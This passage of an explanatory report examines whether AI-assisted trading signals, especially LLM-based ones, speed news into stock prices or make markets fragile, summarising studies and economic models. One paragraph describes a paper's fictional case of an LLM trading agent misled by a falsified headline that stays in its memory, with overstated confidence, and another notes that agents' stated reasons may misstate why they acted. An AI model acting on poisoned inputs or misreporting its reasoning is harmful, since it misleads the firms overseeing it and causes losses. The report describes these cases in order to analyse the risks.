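# Whether AI-assisted trading signals make stock markets less efficient or more fragile

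## What an AI-assisted trading signal is, and what efficient and fragile mean

A trading signal is an estimate, based on data or text, of which way a security's price will move, that investors use to decide what to buy or sell. Signals are much older than computers. An analyst who reads an annual report and concludes that the shares are too cheap has produced one. A signal is AI-assisted when machine learning produces or interprets it, whether a person or a program places the trade. Much of the recent interest concerns large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text. They can analyse news and company filings and produce an assessment in words or numbers.

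Economists and regulators disagree about what these signals do to stock markets. The signals may raise informational efficiency, which is how fully and quickly prices reflect what can be known about a security's value. They may also raise fragility, which is the tendency of a market to turn a moderate shock into a large price move or a loss of liquidity (the ability to trade large amounts quickly at little cost). The proposed mechanisms are faster pricing of news, weaker incentives to do research, crowding, shared errors, herding, trading ahead of disclosures, learned collusion and selling spirals.

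### One signal, from headline to price

Suppose a company's share trades at $100. At nine in the morning, a newswire reports that the company has won a large contract, which makes the share worth $110. Nobody in a real market can observe that value, but assuming it lets us measure how far the price is from what the share is worth.

A fund gives the headline to an LLM and asks it to rate the news as good, bad or neutral for the share over the next few days. The model returns "good", or a score such as 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. This rating is the signal. Before it leads to a trade, a person or a program has to weigh it against the fund's other signals, its risk limits and trading costs, and decide on an order, such as buying 5,000 shares. On the exchange, the order buys shares that other traders have offered for sale, which pushes the price up slightly. Other funds that have reached the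 same view also buy, until the price reaches $110 and further buying is no longer profitable.

A trading signal can be wrong because the information behind it is false. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces a fictional trade that starts from a falsified headline about the chipmaker Nvidia, "NVDA upgraded". The headline reaches an LLM agent, a program built around a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions. The agent stores the conclusion that Nvidia's prospects are good. It orders 2,000 shares two days later and another 1,000 two days after that, because the conclusion stays in its memory after the news item has passed. By day 9 the position has lost money, and the firm opens a review. The agent had put its confidence at 90%, though only 60% of its past calls at that level had been right.

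### Four kinds of program

In algorithmic trading, a program decides the timing, price or size of orders. Most of its history predates language models, and some of it involves no machine learning, so a finding about one kind of program does not automatically apply to another.

| Kind | Usual speed | Main input | What people control |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency algorithm | Microseconds to milliseconds | Quotes and trades, here and in related markets | The code and its limits, in advance |
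| Statistical prediction model | Minutes to months | Past prices, company accounts, other numerical data | The data, the model and often the final portfolio |
| Reinforcement-learning trader | Whatever the designer chooses | The state of the market, plus the profit or loss from its own earlier trades | The reward and the limits, but not the trading rule, which comes out of trial and error |
| LLM research tool | Seconds to minutes per document | News, filings, transcripts of calls with investors | Usually the trade itself |

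These categories overlap. A high-frequency firm may run a statistical model inside its algorithm, and Ren and colleagues describe systems in which developers use reinforcement learning to tune language models directly on trading rewards. They also describe LLM agents that size positions and place orders, some with real money, and these agents no longer fit the last row of the table.

The controls that firms built for older programs also work less well on LLM agents. According to Ren and colleagues, those controls rest on three assumptions: that the logic behind a decision is written down, that the system's only memory is the firm's own record of its positions, and that an approved version always does the same thing with the same inputs. An LLM agent gives its reasons in free text, which may misstate why it acted. It carries beliefs from one session to the next. It may decide differently on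 identical inputs, and the vendor can update the underlying model without the trading firm changing anything.

### The order book and price impact

Most stock exchanges match trades through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Suppose the best offer to buy the $100 share (the bid) is $99.99, and sellers ask $100.01 for the first 400 shares, $100.02 for the next 600 and $100.03 for more after that. The gap between the best bid and the best ask, here two cents, is the bid-ask spread, which is the cost per share of buying a few shares and immediately selling them.

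A trader who wants 1,000 shares immediately buys the first 400 and then the 600 behind them, paying an average of just under $100.02 per share. The best ask is now $100.03, and the midpoint between bid and ask has risen from $100.00 to $100.01. This one-cent rise is the order's price impact, or how far an order of that size moves the price. In a liquid market the spread is narrow, many shares wait at each price, and new offers soon replace those a large order uses up.

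Economists often reduce all this to a linear rule:

price change = λ × net order flow

Net order flow is the number of shares bought by traders who accept a standing offer, minus the number sold by traders who accept a standing bid. The price impact per share is λ (lambda). In the example, λ is one cent per 1,000 shares, so net buying of one million shares would raise the price by $10, from $100 to $110.

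The rule comes from a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In its simplest version, one trader knows the share's value, others trade for reasons unrelated to value, and dealers see only the total. Because the dealers cannot tell which orders are informed, they raise the price whenever buying exceeds selling. In the model, λ = σ<sub>v</sub> / 2σ<sub>u</sub>, where σ<sub>v</sub> is the dealers' uncertainty about the value and σ<sub>u</sub> is the typical size of the uninformed flow. Impact is therefore high when the dealers are very uncertain about the value and there is little uninformed trading to hide the informed trader's orders. The informed trader limits their buying because each purchase makes the next one more expensive. If only this trader knows that the share is worth $110, they buy 500,000 shares, which raises the price, on average, only to $105.

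The straight line is an approximation, because very large orders tend to move prices less than in proportion to their size. Public news can also move a price with hardly any trading, because dealers who read the headline cancel their offers at $100.01 and post new ones near $110.

### Measuring efficiency

Drift is a price's continued movement in the direction of news after the first reaction. If the share closes at $106 on the day of the contract and rises to $110 over the next two weeks, $4 of the $10 gain came after the first day. If it instead jumps to $113 and falls back to $110, the market overreacted. Researchers measure drift by averaging, over many announcements, the return relative to the market that an investor would have earned by buying after good news and selling after bad news. Drift is a natural test for anything meant to speed up the reading of news, but the late return may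 be fair compensation for a risk that the researcher failed to adjust for.

The variance ratio needs no news at all, only prices. If past price changes give no help in predicting the next one, the variance of returns should grow in proportion to time, and five-day returns should have five times the variance of one-day returns. The ratio for a span of q days is

VR(q) = variance of q-day returns / (q × variance of one-day returns)

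An efficient market should give a ratio of 1. Price moves tend to continue when the ratio is above 1, as happens when prices absorb news slowly, and to reverse when it is below 1, as happens after overreactions or when large orders temporarily move the price. For two days, the ratio is 1 plus the correlation between one day's return and the next. But a price driven by coin tosses would also give a ratio of 1, even though it contains no information.

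For that reason economists also look at how well prices forecast later earnings. They take many companies in one year, divide each one's market value and earnings by its assets, and check how well the market values predicted differences in earnings one, three or five years later. This measures how much information prices contain, while drift measures how quickly they absorb it. Prices might reflect every headline within a second and still predict little about which companies will be earning money in five years, if nobody has done the research.

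### Measuring fragility

Volatility, the standard deviation of returns, is the easiest measure to compute and to misread. When the contract news moves the share from $100 to $110 in a minute, volatility rises even though the market is working as it should. Volatility indicates fragility only when prices move more than the news justifies.

Spreads are more informative, provided they are measured under stress. An average over a calm year is a poor guide to what spreads will be when everybody wants to sell. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) uses spreads this way for gilts, British government bonds. Market intelligence suggested that hedge funds had helped push up French government bond yields by cutting back positions financed with borrowing. Gilt spreads still stayed within historical norms, which the Bank counted as a sign that the gilt market was working well.

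Tail losses are the losses on the worst days. A common measure is expected shortfall, the average loss on, say, the worst 1% of days. It can show differences in risk that volatility misses, since two shares may have the same standard deviation even though one falls 4% on its worst days and the other falls 20%. Its drawback is that bad days are rare, which leaves little data. Ten years of daily prices contain about 25 days in the worst 1%, and if a technology came into wide use two years ago, the prices since then contain perhaps five.

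### Either one without the other

In each of four imaginary markets for the $100 share, the contract news comes out one day, and on another day a fund with no special information about the company sells 200,000 shares because it needs cash.

In an efficient and sturdy market, one that is deep and closely watched, the price reaches $110 within a minute of the news. The cash sale lowers the price by one cent per 1,000 shares, or $2 in total, and bargain hunters bring it back to $110 by the afternoon.

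The same market would be efficient and fragile if a handful of fast programs supplied nearly all the standing orders. It would look no different on the day of the news. But when selling picked up, the programs would all withdraw their quotes and λ would jump to 7.5 cents per 1,000 shares, so the same cash sale would lower the price by $15.

The third market is inefficient but not fragile. Patient pension funds hold most of the shares. They are slow to read headlines, so the price takes three weeks to reach $110, but they are always willing to buy a little below the last price, so the cash sale costs only $2. The fourth market, for shares in a small company that no analyst follows and few dealers quote, is both inefficient and fragile. The price takes three weeks to reflect the news, and the cash sale costs $15.

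The market of fast programs is hard to study because it would pass every efficiency test run on ordinary days. It is also very inefficient during the hours when its price is $15 too low, but those hours barely change an average taken over years.

### Who uses AI, and for what

Ontario's securities regulator, the OSC, separates decision support, in which an AI system gives recommendations or advice, from automation, in which the system manages the portfolio. Current use is overwhelmingly decision support.

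The clearest figures on this come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full survey, which had detailed questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% use agents to support human decisions, 46% have agents that act within set restrictions, 22% have agents with conditional autonomy, which need human approval for certain actions, and only 2% have agents with broad autonomy. The shares overlap because one firm can run several kinds. No more than 9% use agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or expect to in the coming year. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee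 considers the use of agents in systemically important functions still limited.

Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group are expanding their use of AI in investment research and operations, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*. But Citadel, Bridgewater, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report relayed in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

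Estimates of AI use among investment funds depend a good deal on who answered the survey. Knab's *EFAMA survey* (2026) reports that 64% of 125 European asset managers have AI in live use. *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, reports that 53% of investment firms and investment managers have no AI use case, not even an experimental one. Firm size probably explains part of the gap. Among all 732 firms in the ESMA survey, 96% of the large ones use AI or plan to, while 65% of those with fewer than ten staff have no use case. Timing may explain some of the rest, as ESMA launched its survey in February 2025. Participation in the ESMA survey was also voluntary, and Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal* notes ESMA's warning that the results do not necessarily represent all EU securities firms.

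*The Use of AI by Financial Market Participants in France* (2026), a study by the French regulator AMF, found that nearly 86% of 21 fund managers use AI or intend to within a year. The uses closest to their core business are screening, extracting and analysing financial data to help portfolio managers make decisions. All the financial firms in the study together described 106 uses in detail, and only 1% of these applied directly to providing investment services. Drafting, translating and summarising were far more common.

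Among private investors the answer turns on the question:

- The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports on 666 people in Britain aged 18 to 40 who own investments or would consider buying some. Four in five have used AI for help with investing, and 38% think it fine to make an investment decision on AI output alone.
- International Adviser's *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions* gives 23% for British retail investors of all ages, from a study by the asset manager Fidelity International. The share is 36% among those under 35 and 5% among those over 55.
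- eToro's *Retail investors flock to AI tools* (2025) asked about something closer to a trade. In the broker's survey of 11,000 retail investors in 13 countries, 19% used AI tools to pick or alter investments, up from 13% a year earlier.
- In France, the AMF found that 11% of the population use AI to look for information before investing, and 26% of those who first bought listed shares within the past three years.

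None of these percentages is a share of trading volume. A survey of firms counts a two-person adviser and a global bank once each, and a firm can count as an adopter whether its AI agent picks shares or only summarises emails. If 80% of firms use AI for research but the other 20% account for 90% of trading volume, AI-assisted signals can influence at most 10% of that volume. The percentages can just as easily understate AI's share of trading, because the largest firms, which trade the most, are also the most likely to use AI.

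## Whether machine reading gets news into prices faster

The argument that AI-assisted signals make markets more efficient rests on four premises:

1. Investors underreact to public news, because reading it and working out what it means takes time and skill.
2. AI lowers that cost.
3. The people who use AI trade on its output.
4. Their trades push the price to the level that the news justifies, and the drift disappears.

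Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, build a formal model along these lines. Attentive investors understand most of a news item at once, while inattentive ones understand part of it and catch up later. The price is an average of their estimates, weighted by precision. Suppose a contract again makes a $100 share worth $110 and the two groups carry equal weight. The attentive investors see the whole $10 gain, but the others see only $4 of it, so the price rises to $107 and then drifts up another $3. If an LLM helps the inattentive investors see $8 of the gain, the price goes straight to $109, which leaves only $1 of drift.

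### Algorithmic trading before language models

The best-known early evidence on computers and prices comes from the New York Stock Exchange in 2003. Until then, clerks typed in the best bid and ask for each share by hand and could barely keep up. The exchange then introduced "autoquote", software that published a new quote whenever the order book changed. This helped trading algorithms by giving them much faster feedback. The exchange moved six stocks to autoquote on 29 January, more than 200 during the next two months, and the rest on 27 May.

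In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2008, published in a journal in 2011), Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld used the staged introduction of autoquote to test whether algorithmic trading caused spreads to narrow. The two had coincided for years, but algorithmic traders may simply prefer liquid shares. The researchers therefore compared shares that already had autoquote with shares still waiting for it on the same days, following 1,082 stocks from December 2002 to July 2003. They could not see which orders came from programs, so they estimated algorithmic trading from the number of electronic messages relative to trading volume.

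Among the largest fifth of companies, message traffic rose by about 50%. The quoted half-spread, which is half the gap between the bid and ask prices, narrowed by 0.50 basis points (hundredths of a percent), against an average of 5.31 over 2001–2005. Information also reached prices differently, with more of each price movement coming through revised quotes and less through trades. A program that raises its asking price as soon as the market moves is less likely to sell too cheaply to someone better informed, so it can quote a narrower spread. Hendershott and colleagues found no reliable effect in smaller companies. That may be because the exchange switched most of them over on the last date, which left few shares to compare them with.

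Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2013), in *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, had better data on who was trading. Nasdaq gave them records that marked every trade by 26 high-frequency firms in 120 stocks during 2008 and 2009. They split each share's price, second by second, into an efficient value and a temporary pricing error:

price = value + pricing error

change in value = κ × (unexpected net buying by high-frequency firms) + other information

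pricing error = φ × (previous error) + ψ × (net buying by high-frequency firms) + noise

In large stocks, κ (kappa) was positive, at 0.21 basis points per $10,000 of net buying, which means that the firms bought when the value was rising. Their ψ (psi) was negative, which means that they traded against pricing errors. Both signs were the same on the most volatile tenth of days. On average, these firms made prices more accurate, but their trades predicted price changes no more than three or four seconds ahead. The data don't establish what other traders would have done without the high-frequency firms, and they exclude the trading desks of large banks such as Goldman Sachs.

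Brogaard and colleagues found that high-frequency firms moved information into prices through orders that accepted other people's quotes, and that the firms' own standing orders tended to lose out to better-informed traders. Later research, summarised on an Imperial College London event page, attributes 60–80% of price discovery to high-frequency traders, but mainly through their standing orders, known as limit orders. That fits the evidence from New York, where prices came to move through revised quotes.

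These studies support the claim that programs bring prices into line with other prices, order flow and scheduled data releases within seconds. They provide little evidence on whether prices correctly reflect the information in a merger announcement or the footnotes of an annual report. Getting a price right three seconds sooner also does little to help a company decide whether to build a factory.

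### GPT-4 and the headlines

Lopez-Lira and Tang tested whether a general-purpose LLM can interpret company news. They collected 159,137 headlines about 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024. They told GPT-4 to pretend to be a financial expert experienced in recommending stocks, and asked it whether each headline was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. GPT-4 had to answer "YES" for good news, "NO" for bad news or "UNKNOWN", and explain its answer in one sentence. The researchers scored these answers as 1, −1 and 0. They gave the model only the headline and did not train it on share prices.

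A December 2023 headline reported that the health insurer Cigna had dropped its pursuit of a rival, Humana, and planned a large share buyback. A data vendor's sentiment tool scored the headline 0.65 for Humana, meaning good news. GPT-4 answered "NO", meaning bad news, on the grounds that Humana's shareholders might lose the premium a buyer would have paid.

Each day the researchers formed a portfolio on paper. It bought the shares with good news and sold short the shares with bad news, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. They measured the initial reaction separately from the drift that followed:

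| | Overnight news | News during trading hours |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reaction: share of days with a gain | 93.3% | 88.8% |
| Initial reaction: average return | 3.06% | 4.44% |
| Drift: share of days with a gain | 58% | 55% |
| Drift: average return per day | 0.34% | 0.50% |

The hit rates of about 90% count days on which the whole portfolio gained, which can happen even when GPT-4 misjudged several of the shares. Investors could not have earned those gains, because the initial reaction to overnight news is measured from the previous day's close, before the headline came out, to the next morning's opening price. They could have traded only on the drift that followed, which averaged 0.34% between the opening and the close and another 0.19% the next day. Lopez-Lira and Tang found no reliable drift after that. By these figures, about 85% of the price movement had already happened when the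 market opened.

Some of the evidence suggests that the remaining 15% arises because some news is hard to interpret. Prices showed no significant drift after headlines about earnings or clinical trials, but they drifted by 26 basis points after reports of company insiders trading their own shares and by 34 after presentations at healthcare conferences. GPT-4 predicted the drift better than the weaker GPT-3.5, and its lead was large for both insider trades and healthcare presentations. Much smaller models such as GPT-1 and GPT-2 could not predict drift at all.

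Other results fit this explanation poorly. Prices also drifted by 22 basis points after dividend announcements, which are among the simplest company news and which GPT-3.5 handled about as well as GPT-4. When the researchers divided headlines by how hard the text was to read, GPT-4's hit rate for the drift was 55% on the harder half and 57% on the easier half. The drift was also much larger in small companies and after bad news. Small companies' shares are expensive to trade, and profiting from bad news usually requires selling short, which costs more and faces legal restrictions. An LLM doesn't reduce those costs. If they cause much of the drift, the first premise is only partly true, and machine reading will remove only part of the delay.

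### Look-ahead bias

A test of this kind can't measure a model's ability to predict share prices if the model's training text already contains the outcome. Suppose a researcher gives a model trained on text up to 2024 a headline from January 2023 about Silicon Valley Bank's quarterly results, and asks how the shares will do over the next three months. The bank failed that March, and the training text includes many articles about the failure. A prediction that the shares will fall would then reflect recall rather than judgement. Researchers call this look-ahead bias, and it makes a strategy look far more profitable in a historical test than it would have been at the time.

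Lopez-Lira and Tang, in a separate study with Zhu, found that models still recalled past outcomes when told to ignore what happened later. Hiding names and dates failed as well, because the models could reconstruct them from small clues. The researchers found no recall of events after the training text ended. The headline study therefore begins in October 2021, since the training text of the GPT-4 version it used stops in September 2021.

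Another approach is to train models only on text published up to a chosen date. *DatedGPT* (2026) applies such models to 61,290 records of company headlines from 2014 to 2024, using a prompt much like the one above. The models' ratings still predicted the next day's returns, and the effect was statistically significant. This result matters because it covers a decade, while the GPT-4 test covers less than three years.

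The cleanest test is a live one, run before anyone knows the outcome. Chicago Booth's *How AI Is Helping to Explain Stock-Price Moves* describes such a test, in which Ralph Koijen and Bradford Levy ran three leading models on nearly 2,000 earnings announcements in late 2025. The best models explained about 17% of the variation in same-day share price moves, compared with about 5% for the usual measure, the gap between reported earnings and analysts' forecasts. The models appeared to draw on details of the earnings calls that the numbers did not capture, such as executives' guidance and how they discussed the results.

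Test results that look-ahead bias cannot explain therefore strongly support the second premise, that AI lowers the cost of interpreting news. But Koijen and Levy measured how well AI accounts for the market's first-day reaction, and a model can match that reaction closely without being faster or more accurate than the market.

### From reading to trading

Better reading changes prices only if someone trades on it. Before costs, the overnight headline strategy of Lopez-Lira and Tang earned a cumulative return of about 700% from October 2021 to May 2024. At a cost of 5 basis points for buying and later selling a share, the return fell to a little over 300%, and at 10 basis points to a little over 100%. At 20 basis points the strategy lost money because it replaced nearly all its positions every day. Its daily turnover was about 190%, so trading cost 38 basis points a day, more than the 34 it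 earned before costs.

Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could have profited. These traders would stop once the remaining drift no longer covered their costs, so a small drift could last indefinitely even if they all used an LLM. Many ordinary investors, however, will trade whatever the cost, and if AI leads them to buy more often after good news and less often after bad news, prices will adjust sooner.

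Whether they trade that way seems to depend on where they get their AI-assisted ideas. Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, studied posts about US companies on two websites from June 2022 to December 2024. Seeking Alpha pays its contributors and has editors review each article before publication. WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum known for memes and risky bets, publishes posts immediately. The researchers used GPTZero, a commercial detector, to estimate the probability that AI had written each post. The average probability was close to zero before ChatGPT's release. It peaked at 13.7% on Seeking Alpha in late 2023, before the site began to discourage AI-written articles, and reached 7.1% on WallStreetBets by the end of 2024.

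Writers on Seeking Alpha used AI more when information was scarce, and were 22% more likely to use it when covering a company for the first time in six months. Stocks returned 35 basis points in the week after very optimistic AI-written articles, and the gain did not reverse. Bid-ask spreads narrowed over the next five days. Private investors' net buying also became a better predictor of returns, which suggests they were trading on real information.

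On WallStreetBets, AI use rose by roughly half after periods of heavy buying by private investors. Trading volume and volatility rose after the AI-written posts, but private investors' trades became no better at predicting returns. In the five days after the posts, the odds that a share would have its best day in 21 days rose by 18%. For the most extreme, lottery-like jumps, they rose by 44%. This looks like noise trading, or trading unrelated to a share's value. If so, the third premise holds on WallStreetBets, since people do seem to trade on what AI writes, but their trades do not move prices towards value.

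These findings are associations, and authors chose when to use AI. On Seeking Alpha, they used it more often for companies with little coverage, where prices probably absorb news slowly anyway. On WallStreetBets, they used it when a buying wave was already under way, which might have produced the jumps without AI. The results also changed between drafts. In an earlier version of the paper, *Social Finance in the Age of AI*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that AI-written posts did not predict future returns on either site, and concluded that AI mainly sped up the pricing of existing information. The contrast between the two sites appears in both versions and is more reliable than the 35 basis points, which need confirmation.

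### Whether the drift is disappearing

The most direct evidence for the last premise is the declining performance of the headline strategy. Lopez-Lira and Tang track its annualized Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns. Before trading costs, the ratio for overnight news was 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021, 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 from January to May 2024. They regard this as suggestive evidence that the spread of LLMs has made prices more efficient, but acknowledge that changing market conditions could also have contributed to the decline.

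The Sharpe ratios for late 2021 and early 2024 each come from only a few months of data. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years, so it is about 2 for late 2021 and about 1.5 for early 2024. The fall from 6.54 to 1.22 between those periods is about twice its standard error. The fall between 2022 and 2023 could easily be chance.

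The timing also casts doubt on generative AI as the cause of the drop. The largest drop came between late 2021 and 2022, but OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT until 30 November 2022, and the GPT-4 version in the study dates from March 2023. Lopez-Lira and Tang point out that GPT-3.5 came out in March 2022 and that hedge funds' use of generative AI rose sharply that year. For that early use to explain the drop, a few users would have had to trade heavily on headlines within months. Older text-reading programs might have improved over the same period. Returns on a strategy also tend to fall once researchers publish it, and the first version of this paper appeared in April 2023.

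Look-ahead bias could produce the same pattern. If some text from late 2021 and 2022 were in GPT-4's training data, the strategy would look best in those months. Lopez-Lira and Tang checked for this by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 over time. GPT-4 did better in the later part of the sample, which is the opposite of what look-ahead bias would cause.

The decline may well be real. Lopez-Lira has said that the basic strategy has probably stopped working, according to i3 Invest's *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*. But a decline in one strategy over 32 months cannot show that LLMs caused it. A better test would compare markets that differ only in whether investors have access to AI. ChatGPT outages lasting a few hours create roughly those conditions.

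### News that takes months to price

Two papers from 2026 suggest that prices take much longer than two days to reflect news. In *The Inefficient Pricing of News*, Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues (2026) studied 6.7 million Reuters articles about individual US companies from 1996 to 2022. They used an LLM to turn each article into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the embeddings for each company and month.

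Their main innovation was to remove the predictable part of the news. Much news repeats existing data. An article about a company's strong run on the stock market, for example, adds little to a chart of its share price. The researchers therefore predicted each embedding from the company's industry and 132 characteristics, such as its size and profitability, which accounted for about 10% of the variation. They called the remainder "pure news" and tested whether it forecast returns.

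It did so for up to 18 months. A portfolio that bought the shares with the most favourable pure news and sold short those with the least favourable had a Sharpe ratio of 3.1. The best of the known return patterns the researchers used for comparison reached 1.4 over the same years. Among larger companies the figures were 1.4 and 0.9, so smaller companies explain much of the result but not all of it. To guard against look-ahead bias, the researchers repeated the analysis with models trained only on earlier text. The returns were somewhat lower but still beat every other pattern.

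These findings and those of Lopez-Lira and Tang can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other, especially on earnings. Lopez-Lira and Tang found that prices absorbed earnings headlines at once, whereas Didisheim and colleagues found that investors were slow to digest articles full of figures, such as forecasts of earnings per share. Investors may learn from a headline within minutes that the quarter was good, while the details in the article take months to affect the price. Representing the text with 4,096 numbers can capture many of those details, which are lost in a score of good, bad or neutral.

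Faster trading would not correct all the mispricing that Didisheim and colleagues found. Topics on which investors underreacted made up 62.1% of the portfolio's weight. On the rest, prices overshot and later reversed, most often after ambiguous statements or news that drew a lot of attention. If AI helps more people trade on such stories within seconds, the initial price move may become larger and the price less accurate.

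The sample ends in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT launched, so the study shows how much slowly priced news there was for LLMs to act on, but cannot show whether they have since made prices adjust faster. Investors in 1999 also had no tool that could turn thousands of articles into comparable numbers. The slow pricing supports the premise that the difficulty of processing news slows the market down, although some of the return may be compensation for an unidentified risk.

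Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, used twelve versions of OpenAI's models from 2021 to 2025. Each version's training text stops at a fixed date, so the model roughly summarizes the public record up to that date. The researchers used each version to score the outlook for about 7,000 US shares, adjusting the scores to compare companies within the same sector. Shares with better scores earned higher returns over the next month, even after the researchers accounted for current valuations and other standard predictors. The relationship was strong (a t-statistic of 6.02, where about 2 is the usual threshold) and generally grew over longer periods. Analysts also tended to raise their forecasts for higher-scoring companies later.

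OpenAI usually releases a model well after its training data ends, so investors may not have been able to earn these returns with the same model. The result still means that prices between 2021 and 2025 did not reflect some of the information in public text, even as LLMs spread through the industry.

The pattern was stronger for companies that many analysts follow, the reverse of what the headline study found for small companies, so neglect is an unlikely explanation. Lehner and Lopez-Lira argue that the obstacle is the difficulty of combining remarks from many documents into one view of a company. If they are right, most of these studies, which use AI to rate headlines one at a time, are speeding up a task the market already does well.

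## Whether cheap analysis discourages the search for new information

Traders can make a price more accurate by reacting to existing information or by producing new information. A fund reacts when it buys shares after a headline. An analyst who phones a company's suppliers and learns that its orders have doubled has produced new information. If the analyst's fund then buys shares, the price starts to rise weeks before the company reports its results. AI makes reacting much cheaper. Some economists worry that fast trading technology also removes the profit from producing new information, in which case prices would adjust quickly to announcements but reflect little new information between them.

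### The Grossman–Stiglitz paradox

The worry builds on a paradox from Grossman and Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices revealed everything that investors could learn, an investor who paid for research would do no better than one who just looked at the price, so nobody would pay. But if nobody did any research, prices would reveal nothing, and the first investor to do some would make money. Since neither situation can last, prices have to stay wrong by just enough to repay the people who do the research.

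In their model, part of a share's value v is a signal that any trader can learn by paying a cost c, and the rest is unknowable. Traders who don't pay see only the price. They can't work out the signal exactly, because the price also moves with random changes in the number of shares on offer. Traders keep buying the signal until paying and not paying are equally attractive, which happens when

Var(v | price) = exp(2ac) × Var(v | signal)

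The left side is the uncertainty (variance) that remains for someone who sees only the price. Var(v | signal) is what remains for someone who has bought the signal, and a is the traders' risk aversion. If the signal costs anything, exp(2ac) is greater than 1, so the price is less informative than the signal.

Suppose the value of the $100 share has a standard deviation of $10 before any research (a variance of 100), and the signal reduces the standard deviation to $6 (a variance of 36). Let a be 0.0001 per dollar and c, the cost of the signal, be $2,000. Then exp(2ac) is exp(0.4), or 1.49, and the variance for someone who sees only the price is about 54. The signal removes 64 units of variance, and someone who sees only the price gets 46 of those units, or 72%, without paying for the signal. If an AI tool reduces the cost of the signal to $500, exp(2ac) falls to 1.105, the variance for someone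 who sees only the price falls to about 40, and the share of the reduction they get for free rises to 94%.

In this model, cheaper analysis makes prices more informative, so the paradox alone is no reason to think that AI harms efficiency. It does suggest that AI could reduce liquidity. The condition holds only while some traders buy the signal and others don't. In the example, nobody buys the signal if it costs more than about $5,100, and everybody buys it below some low but positive cost. Once everybody has the same information, they have little reason to trade with each other, so Grossman and Stiglitz expected markets with very informative prices to be thin. Trading would not stop altogether, because real investors also trade when they need cash or have savings to invest.

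AI would make prices less informative only if cheap signals displaced better, more expensive ones. Grossman and Stiglitz's model leaves out this possibility because its traders can buy only one signal.

### When a cheap signal displaces a better one

Dugast and Foucault's *Data Abundance and Asset Price Informativeness* (2017, published in a journal in 2018) models a market with two signals. The "raw" signal arrives early and might be a program's reading of a company filing. The "processed" signal arrives later and might be an analyst's study of the accounts. The share pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. With probability θ (theta) the raw signal gives the true payoff, and otherwise it is a coin toss. Buyers of the processed signal learn whether the raw signal was a coin toss.

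Suppose θ is 0.75 and the raw signal is 1. If enough traders buy on it, the price rises from 0.50 to 0.875. An investor who waited for the processed signal has a 75% chance of learning that the raw signal was genuine. The share is then worth 1, but buying it now yields a profit of only 0.125, compared with 0.50 before the early traders bought. There is also a 25% chance that the raw signal was a coin toss. The share is then worth 0.50 on average, and the investor can profit from the early traders' mistake by selling at 0.875. Overall, the early trading halves the investor's average profit from 0.375 to about 0.19, which weakens the incentive to process the signal.

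The result reverses when the raw signal is unreliable. If θ is 0.2, the early traders raise the average profit on the processed signal from 0.10 to 0.16, because correcting their mistakes is profitable. Dugast and Foucault mention one such mistake from April 2013, when a false report of explosions at the White House appeared on the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account. The Dow Jones index fell 1.45% and recovered within three minutes.

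After allowing for what sellers charge for each signal, Dugast and Foucault find that a cheaper raw signal always reduces demand for the processed one if θ is above about 0.29. Below that level, it can increase demand for the processed signal, but only if the raw signal is cheap enough and the processed one expensive enough. A cheaper raw signal never makes the early price less accurate. It makes the later price less accurate if the processed signal is cheap enough to attract at least as many traders as there are people trading for unrelated reasons. If the processed signal costs more, the later price can become more or less accurate.

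The loss can be considerable. In Dugast and Foucault's example, where θ is again 0.75, the later price removes about 67% of the initial uncertainty when the raw signal is too expensive for anyone to use. When the raw signal is free, the later price removes only 56%, because nobody pays for the processed signal any more.

### Prices in the month before an earnings report

Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, looked for such a loss in data on US shares, with 54,879 observations that each cover one share in one quarter. The study measures how much of the news in an earnings report was already in the price. Lee and Watts (2018), in *Tick Size Tolls*, describe its measure, the price jump ratio:

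jump ratio = return from 1 day before the report to 2 days after / return from 21 days before the report to 2 days after

Suppose good earnings make a $100 share worth $110. If investors who did their own research buy enough to raise the price to $106 before the report, the ratio is about 0.4. If they raise it only to $102, the ratio is about 0.8, and most of the news enters the price through the company's own report.

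Researchers infer algorithmic trading from many trades of fewer than 100 shares, a small average trade, many cancelled orders and few trades relative to orders. Simply comparing shares with more and less algorithmic trading could mislead, because programs may prefer shares that few people research anyway. Weller therefore used each share's earlier price as an instrument, meaning a variable that affects algorithmic trading but should not affect research in any other way. Most US shares trade in steps of one cent, which is 0.1% of a $10 share but only 0.01% of a $100 share. The smaller relative step makes it cheaper for a program to outbid other orders, so high-priced shares attract more algorithmic trading.

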